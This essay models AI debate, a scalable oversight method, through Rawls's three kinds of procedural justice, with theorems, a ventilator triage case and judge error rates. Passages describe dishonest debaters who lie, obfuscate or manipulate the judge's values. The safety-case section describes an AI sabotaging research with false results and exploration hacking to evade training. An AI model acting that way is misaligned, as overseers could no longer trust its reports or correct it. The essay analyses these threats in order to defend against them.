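# Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice as models of AI debate on values

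## What is AI debate, and what are Rawls's three kinds of procedure?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, ultimately a human, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, working at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems to pursue complex human goals.

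Experimenters have mostly tried debate on questions with a known answer, such as what happens in a short story. On questions about values, people disagree about the answers and about whether a right answer exists before the debate starts. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, sorted procedures by whether an independent standard fixes the right outcome and whether the procedure is sure to reach it. Where a debate about values falls in this scheme affects what its operators would have to certify, meaning support with evidence that outsiders can check. It also affects how anyone could detect manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits the judge's reasoning instead of informing it.

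### The debate protocol

The simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The winner's answer is the verdict.
5. The winner gets the reward at the loser's expense, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

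The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as the paper's example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Developers would have a system play the game many times against a copy of itself, and the rewards would gradually shape what the system says. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement raises something the judge had not considered, and the exchange continues until a debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only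 the single line of argument that the debaters think will decide the question, rather than every consideration for and against the two places.

The case for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

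Later experimenters changed the details. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. They randomly assigned one debater to the correct side and the other to the incorrect side, and let the judge decide when to end the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Their debaters wrote at the same time, because earlier evidence suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

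Assigning the sides is a significant change from the original proposal, in which the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. In the experiments, one debater must defend an answer the experimenters know is wrong. They can arrange this only because they have the answer key.

Michael and colleagues use scoring rules that require an answer key for the judge but not for the debaters. The judge ends the debate by giving a probability to each answer. The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and then puts 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.42, while one who continues twice and puts 80% on the wrong answer scores about −2.42. A debater's score is log₂(*q*), where *q* is the probability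 the judge finally gives to that debater's own answer. A developer could therefore train debaters on a question about values without an answer key, but could not use the same method to grade the judge.

### The problem debate is meant to solve, and consultancy

Irving and colleagues start from three levels of difficulty in teaching a machine what people want. In the easiest cases, a person can show the machine what to do. In harder cases, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it lands one. In the hardest cases, the person cannot judge the result because the answer is too complicated or its flaw too subtle. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed in ways the person cannot detect. Debate continues this chain of objections until it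 reaches a point simple enough for the person to judge.

They compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two equally strong players finish the game from that position and count the score. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that know or can do more than their supervisors.

To test whether the opponent contributes anything, experimenters compare debate with a setup that has no opponent, usually consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge still sees two possible answers, and the consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the correct one. They doubled the consultant's length limit, from 750 characters a turn to 1,500, so that the judge would read as much argument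 per round as in a debate.

Consultancy also stands in for how developers already train many language models, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot distinguish a true answer from one that merely sounds true, the model learns to give answers that sound true, whether or not they are. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of this, since a consultant must mislead half the time and an ordinary model may be right far more often. Some have criticized consultancy as a benchmark because it is so harsh. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an alternative called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

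Some experiments have tested debate on more contentious questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, which are factual but sharply disputed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) goes further and uses subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a correct answer to consult. A correct answer may still exist, however, and Rawls's scheme depends on whether one does.

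### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure in section 14 of *A Theory of Justice*, a work of political philosophy first published in 1971. He was discussing how a society should divide what its members produce together. He wanted to design institutions so that any resulting distribution, within a certain range, would be just. To explain what kind of procedure could do that, he compared it with two others.

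In perfect procedural justice, people can say what a fair outcome is before they choose a procedure, and they have a procedure that is sure to produce it. Rawls's example is several people dividing a cake, where the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. An unequal cut would leave the cutter with the smallest piece, so the cutter makes the pieces equal. This assumes that the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible, assumptions Rawls mentions and sets aside. He thought perfect procedures were rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

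A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right outcome is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offence, but no rules of evidence always produce that outcome. A court can follow the law carefully, conduct the proceedings fairly, and still convict an innocent person. Rawls attributed such miscarriages of justice to an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than to human fault. Anyone designing a trial has to look for rules that reach the right result most of the time and are consistent with the law's other aims.

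Rawls's example of pure procedural justice is gambling. Several people make a series of fair bets, in which each bet has an expected gain of zero, everyone bets voluntarily, and nobody cheats. The final distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever it turns out to be. Any division of the original stake could have resulted, and nobody could have picked out the fair one beforehand. Rawls added that the players must actually carry out the betting, because the fairness of the result comes entirely from the fairness of the bets.

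Rawls's three kinds of procedure differ in whether there is an independent standard, meaning a criterion for the right outcome that people can define before the procedure and separately from it. If there is one, the kind also depends on whether any feasible procedure is sure to produce an outcome that meets it.

| Kind of procedure | Does an independent standard exist? | Is a procedure sure to meet it? | Rawls's example |
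|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece |
| Imperfect | Yes | No feasible procedure is | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | There is no standard to meet; the outcome is right because a fair procedure, properly carried out, produced it | A series of fair bets |

The rules of a procedure do not always show which kind it is. In Rawls's comparison, utilitarians judge every distribution by an independent standard, the greatest net balance of satisfaction, so they see a society's institutions as an imperfect procedure for meeting it. Rawls hoped to treat the distribution of shares under just institutions as a matter of pure procedure. He and a utilitarian could classify the same constitution, markets and taxes differently because they disagree about whether a standard exists outside them. Similarly, two observers of a debate about values might agree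 on everything that was said but disagree about whether the verdict could have been mistaken.

Irving and colleagues seem to assume that a moral view can be wrong by a standard independent of the debate. They grant that a reader who trusts debate to settle whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog may still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They worry that judges may not let an argument change moral sentiments that were wrong at the start, and a sentiment can be wrong at the start only if something other than the debate makes it wrong.

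Applying Rawls's scheme to debate is an analogy that needs testing, because he was classifying ways to reach just outcomes, whereas a debate yields an answer to a question. His example of a trial fits debate best, since a court also answers a question after hearing two sides, and Irving and colleagues treat legal argument as a useful comparison. His example of fair bets fits least well. Most people will accept that a gambler's winnings are fair because the bets were fair, but it is much less obvious that an answer could be correct because the debate was fair.

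In section 24, Rawls also used pure procedure to settle which principles of justice are correct, which is much closer to a question about values than sharing out goods is. He imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own class, talents or aims in life, and he designed this situation, the original position, so that whatever principles they agreed on would be just. But AI debaters are rivals by design, whereas people in the original position have no grounds for bargaining, and any one of them could do the reasoning for all. The judge of an AI debate also knows his or her own class, talents and aims.

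### One ventilator, two patients

A medical case illustrates the differences. A hospital has one ventilator. The patient using it has a 20% chance of survival, and a new patient who also needs it has an 80% chance. One debater argues that the doctors may move the ventilator to the new patient, and the other argues that they may not.

Part of the question is factual. The doctors may have misjudged the chances, and records of similar patients would help show whether they did. The other part is about values, namely whether already having the ventilator gives the first patient a claim to it.

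Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020) argue in *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?* that it is not. They consider a man of 75 who has spent two weeks on a ventilator and has a chance of survival below 10%, and a healthier man of 55 who arrives with a chance above 50%. They think that when a patient arrives has no moral weight, and that either decision deprives someone of the chance to live. They also argue that doctors who believe they cannot later withdraw a ventilator may refuse it to patients with doubtful prospects, which would leave machines idle. In 2020 the British Medical Association saw no ethical difference between withdrawing treatment and withholding it, while the Medical Defence Union, also British, told doctors to get a court ruling before withdrawing treatment that was in a patient's interests.

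*Influence of Community and Culture* records discussions in which most members of the public came to accept moving a ventilator from a patient who was not improving. Some rejected the practice altogether, partly because they thought it unfair to a patient who had already met the criteria for receiving the ventilator.

For *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) surveyed 763 people in the United Kingdom and told them to take the patients' chances as known, so that they were judging mainly a question of values. In three of four pairings, a majority of between 58% and 86% would take the ventilator from the patient with the worse odds. The pairing closest to the case here compared a 10% chance with an 80% chance. In every pairing, though, fewer people favoured the patient with the better odds when this meant withdrawing treatment than when both patients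 were still waiting, so some respondents gave weight to already having the ventilator. The survey measures opinion, so it would supply an independent standard only if the right answer were whatever most people think.

Suppose the judge decides that the doctors may move the ventilator. If debate is a perfect procedure, that verdict is sure to be right. If it is an imperfect procedure, the verdict is evidence of the right answer but could be wrong even after a faultless debate. If it is a pure procedure, there is no right answer before the debate, and the doctors may move the ventilator because a fair debate, properly carried out, reached that verdict.

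## Could debate be a perfect procedure?

Rawls's way of dividing a cake is sure to meet its standard if certain assumptions about the cutter hold. Computer scientists have proved theorems about debate with the same structure. The standard is the correct answer to a precisely defined question, and the guarantee is that an honest debater can win, given assumptions about what the debaters can work out and how reliably the judge decides. To certify a debate as a perfect procedure, someone would need a correct proof and would have to show that its assumptions hold for the actual debaters and judge.

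### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program that never makes mistakes. "Fast" here means that the program runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use P to mean the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.

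A larger class, NP, contains the questions for which a program can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. One example is whether a large number has a factor below a certain size. Finding such a factor can be very hard, but checking one takes a single division. A judge who checks one system's answer, with no opponent present, can settle only questions in NP.

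An opponent extends the judge's reach. Suppose the first debater says *x*, the second replies *y*, and the judge's decision on question *q* is H(*q*, *x*, *y*), where 1 means that the first debater wins. The first debater has a winning opening if

∃*x* ∀*y*: H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is some statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. Longer debates add more layers of "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. They include who would win a turn-limited game of Go from a given position if both sides played perfectly. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

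Optimal play is a demanding assumption, because finding the best statement may require searching through more possible debates than any computer could examine. The theorem also shows only that a suitable judging program exists for each type of question, not that a given person would judge the same way. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

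### Eight survival estimates

Irving and colleagues show how such a debate could count the prime numbers below some very large number. Their method also works on a small scale. Suppose a hospital has estimated eight patients' chances of survival, in per cent, as 20, 80, 35, 60, 45, 70, 10 and 55. The estimates add up to 375, so the hospital should expect 3.75 survivors on average. The judge has time to look up only one patient's record. One debater, the claimant, says the total is 395.

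The claimant must split this total into two subtotals that add up to it. Because the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too. The opponent, who knows all eight estimates, names a false subtotal, and the claimant must split it the same way.

| Round | Claimant's subtotals | True subtotals | Opponent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients 1–4: 195; patients 5–8: 200 | 195; 180 | Patients 5–8 |
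| 2 | Patients 5–6: 115; patients 7–8: 85 | 115; 65 | Patients 7–8 |
| 3 | Patient 7: 10; patient 8: 75 | 10; 55 | Patient 8 |

The judge looks up patient 8, finds 55 instead of 75, and decides for the opponent. The claimant could have hidden the extra 20 points elsewhere or spread them over several patients, but in every round the opponent could still have named a half with a false subtotal. A claimant who gives the true total can give true subtotals throughout, and the final record will confirm whichever entry the opponent picks. Against a competent opponent, the claimant can therefore win only by telling the truth. Each extra round doubles the length of list the debaters can handle, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million entries, and the judge still looks up only one.

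In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge needs to read. In their method, one debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a single step, and the judge checks that step. If the calculation consists of *s* simple logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. They also proved that, with all-powerful debaters, a similarly small amount of reading is enough for every question that debate can efficiently decide. This saves the judge a great deal of time but makes the verdict depend on a single check.

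### A judge who misreads one entry in ten

If the judge gets the final comparison wrong 10% of the time, at random, the wrong side wins one debate in ten. The eight records still have a correct sum, so there is still an independent standard for the outcome, but debate is no longer guaranteed to meet it and is therefore an imperfect procedure. If the mistakes are independent, reading the entry three times and taking the majority result cuts the error rate to 2.8%, and five readings cut it to about 0.9%, but no number of readings brings it to zero.

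Rereading does not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Suppose each entry has a 10% chance of being so badly written, or otherwise confusing, that the judge will always accept a certain false figure for it. The chance that at least one of the eight entries is like this is 57%. If there is one, a claimant who knows the judge well can put the whole lie in that entry, and the opponent has to lead the judge there because everything else the claimant said is true.

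Irving and colleagues worry about a human version of this problem, belief bias, which is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate in practice. It is still unknown whether people are above that threshold.

Misjudged debates can do further damage during training, because the debaters have to learn what the judge accepts from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that training may never find a winning honest strategy even when one exists. They also constructed problems on which the best learner makes only *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least in proportion to *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge errs in *k* debates. A system that learns from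 ordinary labelled examples can eventually reduce its error rate to the rate of wrong labels, whereas a system trained by debate may never get its error rate down to the judge's. These are worst cases, so they do not show how often errors would multiply in practice, but a developer cannot assume that a judge who is right 90% of the time will produce a system that is right 90% of the time.

### Debaters with limited computing power

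The 2018 theorem allows the honest debater unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a supposed mistake, and a human judges only the disputed step. In the basic version, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

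The most powerful of these protocols use cross-examination, in which a debater can question separate copies of its rival that cannot communicate with each other. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they adopted this technique in debates between people at OpenAI in 2019 because dishonest debaters kept claiming to have meant whatever suited them at that point in the argument. Separate copies have to give consistent answers, which makes such shifts of meaning easier to expose.

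Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to combine studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, but people may disagree about which studies have one. The claimant therefore states how likely a person is to see a flaw in a given study, say 75%. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

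When human answers vary like this, the honest debater is no longer certain to win any given debate. The theorem guarantees that the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make both kinds of error as rare as the operators like. The researcher's plan must also not be too sensitive to small shifts in the raters' answers. If no answer's probability shifts by more than some amount, the probability of the final result must shift by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*².

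These protocols work only if the debater writes out the argument in enough detail that people could check all of it, given enough time. For a very long argument, it would be more practical to give a summary and expand only the disputed part, as the claimant did with the eight estimates, but that creates a new problem.

### Obfuscated arguments and stability

In OpenAI's human debates, Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater could make an argument so large that the opponent could not find the mistake in it, even though they knew there was one. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent failed to show a flaw, so the dishonest debater could win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

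Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it with an example from arithmetic. A debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. To find out which, the opponent would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that, so the opponent can only guess. If the opponent knew that just one of the eight survival estimates had made the total wrong, but not which one, a guess would find it one time in eight. On a list of a million, it would be one time in a million.

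In their solution, prover-estimator debate, one debater (the prover) breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other (the estimator) says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last one. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it is right about whether the probability was too high or too low.

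Suppose one of eight subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a one-in-eight chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimate for it will be off by only 1/8. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by at most 1/64. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that even it can't find.

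The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by giving many of their subclaims low probabilities. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each of its subclaims has at most a probability *ε* of being reversed, its conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being reversed. Suppose a debater claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, are wrong. The probability of that is at most 4*ε*, so *ρ* = 4. An argument that needs all eight of its entries to be right has *ρ* = 8, because it could be certain that one entry is wrong even if each has only a one-in-eight chance of being wrong.

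If the only available arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover. Their guarantee covers the share of questions that the trained system answers correctly but does not identify the ones it gets wrong, so the protocol is more like a court with a known error rate than like cutting a cake. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The researchers had written the 2023 theorem about variable human answers in a form that the proof-checking software Lean could verify.

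Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a guarantee for each individual question. In their protocol, the opponent can win at once by showing that the claimant's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If the claimant is lying, the opponent has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, and at least a 1/*ρ*ᵈ chance of ending on one after *d* rounds. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, the chance of ending on a false subclaim is at least 1 in 64, so 293 repetitions would catch a liar with 99% probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, there would be 970,299 subclaims to check at the bottom level after three rounds.

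In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other debater does. The guarantee in the cake example is weaker in this respect, because an even cut is the cutter's best choice only if the others take the largest pieces.

However, the protocol depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge never makes mistakes, a truthful claimant with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss shows that the claimant is lying. If the judge errs at random 10% of the time, a truthful claimant loses 10% of the repetitions, and a liar may lose as few as 11.25% of them. Distinguishing the two would take thousands of debates and precise knowledge of the judge's error rate.

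Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on these problems. They say all earlier theoretical work on debate treated it this way. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that proves its answer, for calculations that still rely on a black box.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Such a black box is called an oracle. It answers any question in a single step, and nobody can inspect how it does so. In the debate theorems, the oracle usually represents human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of an AI system drafting a legal contract, where correctness is "defined by human judgement". They leave open what happens when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly.

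Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also note that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. They propose a different model, in which a person who may make mistakes checks the claims of one AI system. The model puts limits on the chance of error but doesn't rule error out. More checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim, but each check is another chance to reject a true one. The model covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it cannot settle whether a moral claim is one of them.

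When a step in a debate depends on a value judgement, the theorems guarantee only that the verdict matches what the judge's own judgements imply. This is a moral guarantee only if those judgements are right. If the judge misreads a survival estimate, someone else can check the record, but there is no similar record of whether having a ventilator gives a patient a claim to keep it.

In the ventilator case, the claimant might argue that the doctors may move the machine for the following reasons:

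1. The new patient has an 80% chance of survival, and the first patient has a 20% chance.
2. If both patients were still waiting, this difference would be enough reason to choose the new patient.
3. Already having the ventilator does not give the first patient a claim that outweighs the difference.

The opponent accepts the first two points and challenges the third, so the judge's answer to the third decides the debate. One judge might agree with Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson that the order in which patients arrive doesn't matter morally. Another might agree with the members of the public who thought it unfair to take a ventilator from a patient who had met the criteria for it. The two debates could satisfy every assumption of the theorems and still produce opposite verdicts. If there is an independent standard for this question, one of those verdicts is wrong. Debate could therefore be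 a perfect procedure for working out what a judge's values imply, but an imperfect one for finding out what the doctors are permitted to do.

Asking more people doesn't remove the problem. In the 2023 protocol for variable human answers, the claimant could predict what share of raters would accept the third point, and an accurate prediction would win that step whether or not the majority was right. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for bias, but a vote only reduces mistakes that the judges make independently, not a moral error that most of them share.

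The theorems also help with a different problem, arguments that are too long for a person to check. The ventilator argument has only three points, and a judge could consider all of them. It is hard to judge because reasonable people disagree about one short, easily understood claim. The debaters could break that claim down further, for instance by asking whether an hour's head start should count for as much as two weeks of treatment, but the judge would still have to answer questions about value.

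A person's moral judgements may not be consistent enough for the theorems to apply. Li and colleagues accept a way of breaking down a question only if correct answers to the smaller questions lead to the correct answer to the main one. But a judge might believe both that the order of arrival should not matter and that doctors may never remove treatment from someone who would die without it. A debater could then get the judge to approve or forbid moving the ventilator, depending on which belief the debater starts from. In that case, the judge's beliefs don't imply a single answer that the verdict should match.

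The theorems also treat the judge's answer to each question, or the probability of each answer, as fixed before the debate begins. A debater who changes the judge's values during the debate breaks this assumption, so the theorems do not show that debate would defeat this kind of manipulation.

On some views of ethics, what is right for a person is whatever follows from that person's considered judgements. A debate that met all the assumptions would then be a perfect procedure for the person judging it, because the outcome would be guaranteed to agree with their values. But the hospital would still have to make one decision about two patients, and judges with different values would give it different answers, each guaranteed to agree with the values of the judge who gave it.

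## If debate is an imperfect procedure, what must be certified?

Rawls's example of an imperfect procedure is a criminal trial, in which a court can behave properly and still convict the wrong person. If debates about values are imperfect in the same way, a record showing that the debaters followed the rules and the judge read every word does not establish that the verdict is right.

Anyone who wants others to rely on the verdict would also have to certify how often such debates reach the wrong verdict, why that error rate should hold for questions whose answers nobody can check, and how the operators will correct mistakes. What counts as a mistake depends on what the verdict is supposed to match.

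### Candidates for the independent standard

One candidate is a moral fact. On this view, it is either true or false that the doctors may move the ventilator, whatever the judge, the patients or the public believe. This resembles the question of guilt in a trial, except that no later discovery, such as a DNA match, could expose a wrong answer. Irving and Askell (2019) note in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people disagree about whether any action is good in this universal sense. They add that developers cannot yet use it as a training target anyway.

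A moral theory could supply the standard instead, as utilitarianism does in Rawls's comparison. A hospital that adopted utilitarianism could check its judges' verdicts against what the theory recommends. If only survival counts, and whoever goes without the ventilator will die, moving the machine raises the expected number of survivors from 0.2 to 0.8. A fuller calculation would include effects on other patients. But an error rate measured this way would matter only to people who accept the theory. Someone who thinks the first patient has a claim to the machine could believe that a judge who always agreed with the calculation was making the same mistake every time.

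Irving and Askell propose a standard that depends on the person answering. The right answer is the one that person would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped to avoid them. Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, a term Rawls introduced for the point at which someone has adjusted general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

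This standard depends on the judge's values, but it is independent of any one debate. A judge who has read six short statements may decide that the doctors can move the ventilator, even though the same judge would decide the opposite after hearing every argument and thinking for a year. That verdict is wrong even if nobody ever finds out. If two debates before the same judge end in opposite verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. The standard can be independent even if nobody knows in advance which outcome meets it, just as a court can define guilt without knowing who is guilty.

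Irving and Askell are unsure whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychology. If a judge's final view depended on which arguments came first, there might be several equilibria, and a debate that led to any one of them would be correct by this standard. Irving and Askell also expect that people and cultures would still disagree at reflective equilibrium. The hospital would therefore have to say whose reflective equilibrium its verdicts should match before it could count any verdict as an error.

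### How much one verdict shows

Suppose a judge picks the right answer in 75% of debates, whichever side is right. A verdict then multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 0.75/0.25, or 3. In general, for a judge with accuracy *a*,

odds after the verdict = odds before it × *a*/(1 − *a*).

If an answer had a 50% chance of being right before the debate, its odds were 1 to 1. A verdict in its favour triples them to 3 to 1, which is 75%. If it had only a 20% chance, its odds were 1 to 4, and the same verdict triples them to 3 to 4, which is 43%, so the winning answer is still more likely to be wrong than right.

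| Probability before the debate | After a win, judge 60% accurate | After a win, judge 75% accurate | After a win, judge 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 92% | 97% |

For a question about values, the starting probability is how likely someone thought the answer was to be right before the debate, and reasonable people may start far apart. A person who gave moving the ventilator a 20% chance of being right and another who gave it 50% could accept the same verdict as evidence, agree about the judge's accuracy, and still disagree about what the doctors may do. The calculation also assumes that the verdict adds new evidence. If the judge favoured moving the ventilator because of an intuition that the second person had already relied on to reach 50%, that person would count the same intuition twice by updating on the verdict.

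The accuracy figure is uncertain too. If a judge gets 75 out of 100 trial debates right, the true accuracy could easily be from about 66% to 83%. At 66%, a verdict would not quite double the odds. If the judge recognises the right answer more easily on one side than the other, the calculation also needs a separate accuracy figure for each side.

### Carrying the error rate over

Irving and Askell point out a problem with measuring a judge's accuracy. If developers already have the right answers to a set of questions, they can train a system on those answers directly and do not need debate, but without the answers they cannot tell whether debate worked. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, then moving towards harder questions involving values. This helps only if people who judge well in one subject also judge well in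 others. Expertise often fails to transfer in this way, and although Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer better, they say researchers would have to test this.

Some tests can detect errors without a full answer key. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés, with names that sounded either white or African American, and found that the name affected the chance of a response. Nobody knew which applicants the employers should hire, but most people would agree that the name should not matter. A hospital could similarly run each ventilator debate twice, changing only the patients' names. If the two verdicts conflict, at least one is wrong, so if 20% of the pairs conflict, at least 10% of the verdicts are wrong. The true error rate could be higher, because a judge who makes the same mistake both times passes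 the test.

The difficulty increases when experts also disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) criticises oversight methods, including debate, for assuming that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on every smaller question. Breaking up a hard question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But in the ventilator argument, whether the first patient has a claim to the machine may be no easier to judge than the original question.

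An error rate may also fail to carry over if, as Irving and Askell suggest, debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow arguments they could not have thought of, and who will give up a bias once someone exposes it, gets better answers with the debaters' help. A judge who welcomes any statement that confirms a bias gets worse answers, because the debaters' best way to win is to supply such statements. If this is right, debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it.

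Majority voting has a similar threshold that can be calculated exactly. If seven people vote independently, the majority is right 71% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but only 29% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Irving and Askell describe their threshold for debate only as an intuition. They allow that debate may neither clearly work nor clearly fail for a wide range of middling judges, or that the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many.

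Carro and colleagues observed something like amplification when they used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Debate made the model more accurate when its instructions gave it a true general belief about the topic, and less accurate when they gave it a false one. Several other models improved in both conditions.

The threshold matters for certification because stronger debaters would make a judge above it more accurate and a judge below it less accurate. Operators would therefore need to measure accuracy at several levels of debating skill. Irving and Askell warn that honesty might win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. A judge could also be above the threshold for questions about survival statistics but below it for questions about what the doctors owe the first patient.

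### The debate safety case

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where people use it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They were mainly concerned that the system might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. To prevent this, the company would train the system through debate to give correct answers. The case depends on four claims.

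1. Training has taught the debaters to play almost as well as they can.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in no more than a known fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit once the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The main threat to claim 1 is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying a strategy that would win, so training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument. A judge who saw only the weaker arguments could find them convincing, and the developer might conclude that training had finished. Buhl and colleagues list several possible ways to detect exploration hacking but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

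Claim 2 is harder to support because the developer cannot check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process called *M*, which would be impractical to run. *M* would work through every possible argument and counterargument, and human judges, or a model simulating them, would decide every branch. The developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and then argue that *M*'s answers are mostly true.

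For a question about values, *M* looks a little like reflective equilibrium, since both involve considering every argument. But *M* relies on judges with their present biases, whereas reflective equilibrium is what they would think without those biases, so a debate could reproduce *M* exactly and still fail to meet the standard.

*M* could go wrong even on factual questions. Some truths may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument because people know them only from long experience. A debater might use a word in different senses in different branches, and no judge would see both uses. Small errors might change the conclusion, a stability problem that prover-estimator debate also faces. The judges might also be unreliable.

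Buhl and colleagues call the requirement for reliable judges "good human input" and expect it to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They worry mainly about systematic errors, such as a tendency to accept claims that appeal to the judge's emotions. They expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, although Lechner and colleagues' worst cases show that this is not guaranteed.

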